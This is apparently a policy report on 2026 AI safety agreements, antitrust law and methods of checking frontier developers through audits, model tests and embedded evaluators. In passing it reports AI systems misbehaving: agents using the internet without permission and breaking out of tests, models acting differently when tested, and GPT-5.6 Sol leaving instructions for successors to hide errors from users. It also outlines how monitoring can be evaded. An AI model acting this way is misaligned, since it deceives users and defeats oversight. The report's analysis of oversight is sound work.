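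The hold-out's speed probably depends on how much it relies on the members' work. A company that copies published methods, or trains its models on the answers of stronger ones, will slow down when the leaders produce less for it to copy, but a company with its own ideas and enough chips won't. The top row describes a hold-out whose models have begun to speed up its own research, which would make a slowdown much harder to sustain.

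The gap between public releases is only a rough guide to L for Chinese developers and makers of open-weight models. The leaders keep some models unreleased, so they may be further ahead than the gap suggests, but a hold-out may have unreleased models too. Members would do better to review the slowdown whenever they learn something about the hold-out's progress than to fix its length in advance.

A hold-out can also do harm without catching up, because a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on how it compares with other models. If a model at today's frontier can break into critical systems, a developer a year behind may have a similar one next year. If that model's weights are open, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them. A partial slowdown therefore helps most if members spend some of the extra time on defences against the models that others will build.

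Security also becomes more expensive. Under Anthropic's recommendations for the most capable models, developers would protect model weights against the strongest likely attacker outside a credible safety regime. Developers inside the regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats, but each powerful company or state that stays out raises the level of security every member needs.

### Why hold-outs distrust the leaders

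Those left out may suspect that the agreement exists to keep them behind. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, argued that the leading companies' calls for stricter safety could preserve their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral warned of "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". Both companies compete with the leaders and so have a commercial reason to object, but a slowdown limited to the leaders would still give those leaders power over the terms.

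InfoCom reports that lawyers have warned a joint slowdown could count as an illegal restriction of output under US competition rules. Amodei wants the government to consider an exemption for safety work, but OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thinks the companies don't need one.

Distrust is deepest between the United States and China. President Trump has rejected a slowdown on the grounds that China would get ahead. This is the argument for staying at the frontier, applied to countries. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University, gives a Chinese view of the rivalry. She writes that American institutions largely set the standards by which American companies' models are judged, and that access to Anthropic's Mythos followed political alliances more than safety records. She also writes that terms such as "safety case" and "responsible scaling"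 have become tools of industrial policy that protect selected firms and make export controls look respectable.

Amodei's plan calls for both cooperating with China on safety and continuing to control what it can buy. Export controls make sense for the members of a partial agreement, because limiting a hold-out's chips slows it down and gives the members more time. But to a Chinese developer, the same policy looks like a request to slow down from a country that is already trying to force it to.

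Dong's claim that American safety policy protects American firms is weaker. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department cited national security in an export-control directive that ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release. If Dong were right, the order should have helped Anthropic, but it hurt the company. The order still supports her broader point that Washington treats access to these models as a matter of national power.

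Dong also accepts that a Chinese pledge of openness on safety, however sincere, offers Washington little reassurance without outside verification. She thinks it is a mistake to rebuild trust first and cooperate afterwards, since Cold War arms control relied on inspections and satellite images from the start. She proposes that scientists from both countries, along with others, decide together what to test and what evidence to require. A Chinese developer would find it harder to dismiss a test as American industrial policy if Chinese scientists had helped design it, and an American developer would have less reason to treat every Chinese rival as careless.

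## What do the agreements of 2026 rest on?

Like Dong, Amodei wants rivals to start with evidence and let trust follow. His proposal of 12 September has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who check whether it follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
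3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He defines "pacing" as companies taking adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. It doesn't mean halting training. Rivals would have to negotiate how much time is adequate.

Altman's reply went furthest. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman also said OpenAI would let independent evaluators in. He therefore accepted the first step and the general aim of the other two. Musk's three words of support didn't commit xAI to anything, and Hassabis left the details open. In their replies, none of the three mentioned a limit on how fast a company may improve its models.

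A firmer agreement seemed close at the time. Altman had told Fortune the day before that he expected the leaders to meet and produce a plan, but he wouldn't describe their private discussions. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, noted that nobody had explained what a pause would cover or who would monitor it. Since then, developers have signed three agreements and reportedly planned a fourth, none of which limits the speed of development.

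### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, plus OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

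Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, work with an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole system. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a promise, clearly prompted by the summer's break-ins, that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The promise to monitor models during training goes beyond xAI's own safety framework, which covers only release.

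The auditor assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A developer with weak controls could therefore pass if they work as designed. The accord also names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two clean audits might mean quite different things. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could narrow that gap.

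The board committees will probably be weakest at Meta and xAI, where one person can replace the directors.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

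The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December, its members and the companies set dates. By 31 December, each company is to hire its auditor, form its internal team and announce how it will introduce the controls (CNA, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, which is also the target date for the board committees' first reviews.

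LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls these deadlines binding, while Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor describing the accord itself as nonbinding. The difference matters little in practice, because LaCasse also says it is unknown what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

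Deadlines without penalties still have some use, because anyone will be able to ask each signatory in January who its auditor is. Hiring an auditor is cheap for companies of this size, so failing to do it on time would tell us more about a company than doing it. But the deadlines are mostly for setting up teams and procedures, and a company could meet all of them and still train a model that it can't control.

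### Paris and Dumfries House

On 9 November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, held a remote meeting with governments and companies. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) affirms a shared interest in AI that is safe, secure, useful and widely available. Seven companies signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Libnanews (2026). Developers promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to shut their models down. Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory.

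The directory could be the most useful part. If developers had to report the same kinds of test, outsiders could compare developers without relying on the results each company chose to put in its system card. The directory's usefulness would depend heavily on who decided which results were sensitive, since a developer would be tempted to apply that label to its worst ones.

Some signatories are better able to keep the shutdown promise than others. A company can turn off a model that runs on its own servers, but Mistral publishes models for others to download and can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Still, Mistral had no published safety framework as of July, so its signature at least gives outsiders a commitment to hold it to.

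The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked enforcement power. The governments also hadn't agreed on a common method for monitoring models, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches.

The Dumfries House Principles are looser still. They came out of a meeting King Charles hosted in Scotland in September and confidential discussions that the Ditchley Foundation, a British conference organiser, ran afterwards. The foundation published the ten principles on 4 December. They call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and for humans to remain in control. LaCasse, citing the BBC, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the signatories. An Associated Press report,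 WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, says only that representatives of several of these companies were "on hand".

According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the principles don't aim to prescribe a regulatory system. That makes it unfair to criticise them for failing as one, but it also means nobody could easily show a breach. A developer might call almost any model transparent by design. The wording may matter more later, because the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, and negotiators could borrow language the companies have already accepted.

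### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning their own institution to set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and to certify outside auditors. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September, citing people familiar with the matter, that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026) relays the report in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* without having verified it.

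That last function could help the White House Accord, under which each company picks an auditor by its own criteria. But a certificate from a body run by three leading developers may not satisfy Musk or Zuckerberg, or any rival that already objects to METR's ties with Anthropic.

The plan is modeled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices US brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Two features make those powers effective. US law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join, so a firm can't resign to escape a penalty and keep trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, also oversees FINRA, approves its rules and hears appeals against its decisions.

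As reported, no law would require developers to join the Standards Authority, and no agency would supervise it. Its enforcement powers are undecided. The founders may not be to blame for the lack of supervision. According to The Information, they first wanted federal oversight, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

### Who has promised what

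| Agreement | Developers and other companies named | Main promise | Who can check | Result of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, 29 September | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Internal controls, an external auditor and board oversight | An auditor that each company hires | No known penalty |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and three others | Disclosure of known risks and ways to shut models down | Independent evaluators, and readers of a public directory | No sanctions announced |
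| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December | Reportedly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia | Ten broad principles | No checker identified | None identified |
| Standards Authority, planned | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Probably auditors that it certifies | Undecided |

Anthropic and OpenAI are involved in all four agreements. Among the companies named, Meta and xAI appear only in the White House Accord, Mistral appears only in the Paris Call, and no Chinese developer appears in any. The three unnamed companies in the Paris Call could change this slightly. Participation roughly follows the safety ratings, so the developers that most worry their rivals have generally promised the least.

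Because the last column contains so little, the agreements rest mainly on the signatories' intentions and their fear of embarrassment. In the inequality V + pS > C, an auditor or public directory raises p, the chance of detection, but this has little effect while S, the penalty, is close to zero.

Courts might supply some of the penalty that the agreements lack. If California wins its lawsuit over OpenAI's public assurances about its tests, a company that signs an accord and then ignores it could face greater legal risk, because prosecutors could compare its conduct with its public promise. But they could do so only after a breach, and probably after the damage had occurred.

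### A club that never expels anyone

The chemical industry shows what can happen when unequal companies join a voluntary scheme. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation everywhere. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade group, responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to accept its codes on pollution, accident prevention and other matters, but members reported on their own progress, and the association didn't expel those that fell short.

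Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the emissions that US plants had to report to the government for 1987 to 1996, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. Because large plants emit more and some products are dirtier to make, they compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business. They then compared members of the association with chemical companies outside it.

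Members tended to be dirtier than comparable non-members. King and Lenox found no evidence that joining made companies improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly. The whole industry was getting cleaner during those years, so an association that published only its members' progress could have made the programme look successful.

This wasn't an experiment, and the companies that joined may have differed from the others in ways the data didn't capture. But a simple example shows the incentive to join and then ignore the rules. Suppose membership is worth 4 to a careless developer, because customers and governments take it as a sign of care, and following the rules would cost it 3. If the club never expels anyone, the developer gets 4 by ignoring the rules and only 1 by following them. If the club expels members it catches breaking the rules, following them is the better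 choice only when the chance of getting caught is above 75%. Adding a fine of 6 lowers that threshold to 30%.

Tougher enforcement can also drive members away. If following the rules cost the developer 5 instead of 3, honest membership would no longer be worthwhile. With the same fine, the developer would leave once the chance of getting caught passed 40%. It would then be openly outside the club instead of secretly cheating inside it. That is an improvement because the other members would know not to rely on it, but they would still have an unrestrained rival.

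Responsible Care did do some good. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran's *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that the programme reduced the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by roughly 69%, using methods meant to allow for the fact that companies chose whether to join. The programme plausibly worked better on accidents than on pollution because an explosion damages the owner's factory, while toxic emissions mostly harm other people. Companies therefore had good reason to follow advice on preventing explosions even though nobody forced them to.

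AI developers probably have similar mixed motives. Agents that escape from a test bring lawsuits and bad publicity to the company that ran it, so even a selfish developer would want to learn how its rivals secure their sandboxes. A voluntary standards body could spread that knowledge and make careless companies more competent. It would have much less effect on a developer that knows how to slow down but doesn't want to.

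### Why nuclear operators could discipline one another

Companies sometimes discipline their peers. In 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the companies that ran US reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspection teams, which include experienced staff from other operators, visit and grade each plant about every two years. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of the institute, describes how INPO used annual meetings of chief executives to let the heads of the worst plants know that their peers had seen the grades.

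Peer pressure had limits even there. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, to fix the problems. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO made a difference only after the shutdown, when it told the company's board that senior management was at fault, and the chairman and president soon left.

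Several things gave INPO more influence than the chemical association had. The regulator could step in when persuasion failed, and operators knew it. The industry's mutual insurer required membership and considered INPO's grades when setting premiums, so operators couldn't realistically leave and a bad grade cost them money. INPO also sent people into the plants, whereas Responsible Care had relied on members' own reports.

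Utilities also had less reason than AI developers to hide things from one another. Most sold electricity in separate regions, so an engineer who inspected another company's reactor wasn't learning how to take its customers. An Anthropic engineer inspecting OpenAI could be. AI developers therefore can't easily copy INPO's peer inspections, although Musk has suggested something similar, that rivals review one another's models. Embedded evaluators from outside the industry would avoid part of this problem.

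Rees's title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry. AI developers share some of that risk. Amodei wants every frontier company to act as if the attack on Hugging Face had been its own failure, and politicians responded to the attack by threatening to regulate them all. But chemical companies also shared a damaged reputation after Bhopal, and that didn't make Responsible Care effective against pollution. A common threat gives companies a reason to want discipline, but they still need a way to impose it on a member that refuses.

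INPO keeps its plant reports from the public, which encourages staff to be frank with inspectors but means outsiders have to trust its judgement. Nuclear power also had a regulator that could examine the plants itself. Without a similar regulator for AI, if a Standards Authority kept its reports confidential, the public would have to trust the same companies it was meant to check.

### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

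The more an agreement slows its members down, the more likely it is to break US competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn the most blatant kinds, such as price fixing, whatever their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that a coordinated pause might be the most practical and useful safety measure, but that courts could easily treat it as a restriction of output, one of the classic violations.

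Good intentions might not protect an agreement to pause from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court held that the rule of reason doesn't allow a defence based on the claim that competition itself is unreasonable. Developers that defended a pause by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

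Amodei wants the government to consider an exemption and OpenAI's Chris Lehane sees no need for one, but they may each be right about a different kind of agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists several forms of cooperation that leave each company free to build what it likes, such as testing one another's models and sharing incident reports. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 without a waiver, although Felstead suspects that fear of regulators may have kept unreleased models out of the exercise. The White House Accord and the Paris Call also don't restrict what companies produce. A shared limit on training would restrict it, so Amodei's caution looks justified for that kind of agreement.

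A company can also slow down alone. Anthropic's six-week delay needed no waiver because it wasn't part of an agreement, and rivals could respond with delays of their own. Private talks beforehand would be risky, because a court might infer from them that the companies had made a deal.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the uncertainty by reissuing the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Companies could also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Both options are fairly quick, but neither would stop a customer or a rival from suing, and successful plaintiffs can normally recover three times their losses.

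Only Congress could give firmer protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge many joint research projects under the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes amending it to allow restrictions demonstrably linked to reducing risk, under a process that is transparent, time-limited and open to review. Those conditions would partly address Cohere's and Mistral's complaint that the leaders want to write the rules for everyone else.

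Competition law also restricts how a club can punish outsiders. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members cut their direct wire connections to two nonmember securities firms in Texas, without giving the firms a reason or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that this violated the Sherman Act. A Standards Authority that told cloud providers to stop serving a careless developer could expect a similar lawsuit. Its defense would be stronger if it had fair procedures and the backing of a public regulator.

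A law on pacing would avoid much of the difficulty, because companies that obey the same law haven't made a deal with one another. Amodei's November proposals include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A legal waiting period would also apply to American developers that never signed an agreement.

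## How can a developer's claims be checked by people who do not trust it?

Amodei's proposed waiting period would restrain a dishonest developer only if outsiders could catch it ignoring the rule, and the same is true of every promise in the 2026 agreements. Outsiders can read what a developer publishes, test its models, audit its internal records, station evaluators in its offices or monitor its computing hardware. Methods later in this list rely less on the developer's word but require it to reveal more.

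### Documents and model tests

Published documents are the easiest evidence for a developer to provide. An honest developer gives up little more than staff time by publishing them, provided it omits details that would help attackers. Readers can notice a missing system card or a promise that changed between versions, but not a worrying test result that the developer left out or a model it never announced.

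Outsiders can gather their own evidence by testing a finished model, sometimes without the developer's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen that involved neither company. Before a release, though, testers depend on the developer for access. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests in areas including long autonomous work, deception and cyberattacks.

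A dishonest developer could submit a safer model for testing than the one it sells, or train a model on the questions it expects. Comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the tested and released models would expose a swap. In principle, a double-blind test guards against leaked questions by keeping them secret from the developer, while also keeping the model secret from the outside tester. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments. A developer could still keep its most dangerous model out of such a test.

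Even honest tests have limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to draw conclusions from test results about a model outside the settings in which it was tested. Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, found in earlier work with OpenAI that models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

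Rare behaviour is especially hard to rule out. Suppose testers run a model 3,000 times and never see it attack an outside system. They can be 95% confident that it does so less than about once in 1,000 runs. A model that performs a million tasks a day could still attack nearly 1,000 times a day, even if the test conditions match real use.

Outside tests cost an honest developer some computing power and perhaps a later launch. They reveal little about how it uses its models internally.

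### Audits and the four assurance levels

An audit compares a developer's claims with records the public can't see. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR had access to existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. An audit of computing records could have shown whether OpenAI gave its Superalignment team the chips it had promised.

Auditors can catch a developer that exaggerates or fools itself, but a dishonest developer could withhold a file the auditors didn't know to ask for, coach its staff before interviews, or make awkward decisions without writing them down. Audits also require honest developers to spend staff time on auditors' requests and risk leaks of trade secrets.

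*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. It calls for auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, a nonprofit that studies and tests AI models. All three organisations perform evaluations and would benefit from more demand for them.

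| Level | What the auditors can establish | Status in January 2026 | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best existing practice; proposed as a baseline for all frontier AI | Others think the company is honest but might make mistakes |
| AAL-2 | How the company as a whole handles risk, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers | Others think the company might present its record selectively |
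| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and practices, with still fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible | Others doubt the company's account of important facts |
| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditors about anything significant | Not yet feasible | Others think the company might cheat deliberately |

The last column is an interpretation, since Brundage and colleagues call the choice of level complex. It implies that rivals that suspect one another of deliberate cheating need the fourth level, which nobody can provide yet, while the available levels suit developers that others already trust to some extent.

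Some invented numbers show why distrust calls for a more thorough audit. Suppose an audit never accuses an honest developer but misses some breaches. If it finds nothing, these are the chances that the developer is still hiding one:

| Chance of a hidden breach before the audit | After an audit that catches 30% of breaches | After an audit that catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 50% | 41% | 9% |

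The weak audit leaves the more trusted developer at 7%. An audit would have to catch about 92% of breaches to bring the distrusted developer down to the same figure. A developer with a poor reputation therefore gains little from passing an easy audit.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. They want audit reports to state the conditions under which the findings hold and to expire automatically when those conditions change.

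### What an evaluator can learn from inside

Embedded evaluators can follow such changes as they happen. METR ran the first trial in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that this revealed several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood ran the second trial, a six-day investigation at OpenAI, that summer.

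An evaluator with an employee's access can hear about problems that never appear in a formal report. At OpenAI, for instance, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission about six weeks before the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator in the right meeting or chat channel might have asked why the tests were continuing.

A dishonest developer could still move sensitive work to a team the evaluators never meet, or discuss it on private phones. That would be hard to keep up if many employees knew, but a small group might manage it.

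An honest developer takes on other risks when it lets evaluators in. Charnock and colleagues mention that evaluators may accidentally learn valuable secrets, find improprieties that create legal trouble, and take up staff time. They suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take out of the building, and making them wait before joining a competitor. METR, which evaluates models, reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

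### The September pledges and the evaluators' conditions

When Altman matched Amodei's pledge on 12 September, he promised evaluators "employee-like access". Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

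- Evaluators must be independent and control what they write. No frontier developer may own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make a payment depend on their findings.
- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. They need direct contact with the company's board, and the developer may make only narrow, time-limited redactions.
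- They need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding, when they reach unflattering conclusions.
- Their access should match that of senior staff who do similar risk assessments, except where it would expose data belonging to customers or other outsiders. They should also be able to talk to relevant staff one to one.

Many of the signatories lead or work for evaluation organisations, so they have an interest in wide access and secure funding. But the conditions would also protect readers from a report that the developer had shaped, and other industries have similar rules. Under US banking law, for example, government examiners can inspect banks from inside.

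### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* outlines their tasks, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

- Apollo Research will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers, whether demanding tests can provoke subversion, whether any occurred during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.
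- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests missed. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the main training of a model.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

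Apollo's task is especially relevant because OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for later versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An outside team with access to training data and intermediate versions of a model is much more likely to find out how such behaviour started than a team that can only query the finished model.

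But Apollo's access is much narrower than an employee's. Apollo may examine agreed claims about specified models over specified periods. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo may suggest others. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would discourage an employee who has noticed something wrong and doesn't want a manager to know.

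Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She said none of the four could read the internal Slack messages in which OpenAI employees discuss their work.

The publication terms are better, but they have a gap. Apollo will write two reports, and OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, though it may remove confidential evidence behind a finding. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Requiring corroboration is sensible, since an employee may be mistaken. But suppose a researcher said the company had repeated a test until the model passed. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no record, readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

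OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no settled standards. It said it expects to deepen these relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access.

Critics include three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired, who later said they were worried that the company was retreating from its promise. They may hold a grievance, but one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but he concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's commitment.

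That conclusion is hard to avoid, since few employees would call a list of approved colleagues normal access. OpenAI has so far kept part of its promise, and it calls this a first phase, so it may still deliver the rest.

### What Anthropic had delivered by the end of November

Anthropic announced its main arrangement on 15 October, a month before OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

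The negotiations were less smooth than the announcement suggests. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks. Anthropic apparently became more flexible as the talks went on.

| Condition in the letter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence and editorial control | Strong for METR; weaker for SecureBio and Accenture | Partial for Apollo; doubtful for Goodfire |
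| Several organisations | One with employee-like access, two at an earlier stage | Four, each with its own task |
| Open reporting | No veto, with narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Two reports from Apollo, but OpenAI can withhold evidence |
| Protection from retaliation | Unclear | Unclear |
| Access like that of senior risk staff | Close, with some exceptions | Limited to agreed models, records and employees |

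Anthropic's access terms still fall short in one respect. METR can't see legally privileged material or the models' architecture. It also can't see customers' data, but the letter allows that. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for rivals, although it will generally try to share such details when they matter enough. Architecture can be relevant to safety. For example, a model that did more of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of words would be harder to monitor.

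Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, but it needs the company's approval to publish. This arrangement fails the letter's test of editorial control. Anthropic has three tiers of access. METR is the only organisation in the top tier, and SecureBio is in the lowest. An organisation in the middle tier could publish without approval. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the current review.

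Six people may be too few even with excellent access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares the scheme with the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, but Krell pointed out that big banks get whole teams. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with detailed reports at least once a quarter, which would be demanding for six people.

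Anthropic had therefore come closer to its September pledge than OpenAI had. But so far the comparison is mostly between terms of access. A harder test will come when METR wants to publish something that could drive away Anthropic's customers, or asks for a document Anthropic would prefer not to share.

### Google, Meta and xAI

None of these three companies is publicly known to have let in embedded evaluators by the end of November. According to the letter, Hassabis and Musk are among the leaders who have called for embedding outside organisations, but neither is known to have promised it at his own company.

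Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot makes model tests more credible, but it doesn't let outsiders see how the company trains or uses its models. METR lists xAI among the companies that have given it model access and free usage. Meta has even less evidence of outside checking. All three developers signed the White House Accord, so each should at least get an external auditor.

Google and Meta never made Altman's promise, so it would be unfair to accuse them of breaking it. But a rival has no more reason to rely on their private assurances than on OpenAI's, and it will soon have fewer outside reports to check them against.

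### Who checks the evaluators?

Evaluators have often worked for the companies they now assess, or depend on them in other ways. Olson reports that many safety research organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, accept free tokens for their research and take money from funders focused on existential risk. Some of this is hard to avoid, because people who know how to examine a frontier model have mostly learned by working on one, and a small nonprofit could not afford to pay full price for millions of queries.

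These ties create different problems. A former employee may go easy on friends or be too harsh on a company they left in anger. A funder worried about existential risk has no obvious reason to want a lenient report, but it may want an alarming one. The cash value of free tokens matters less than the developer's ability to stop supplying them.

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million raised over six months. Offending a developer is therefore less of a financial risk for METR than for a consultancy that depends on fees. But METR still needs developers to grant it access, and an evaluator that loses access after a critical report loses its main source of evidence.

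Accenture has a more conventional conflict of interest. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work, and that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced a commercial partnership with Anthropic that included training about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. That looks like the "other significant commercial business" that the letter's signatories want to rule out.

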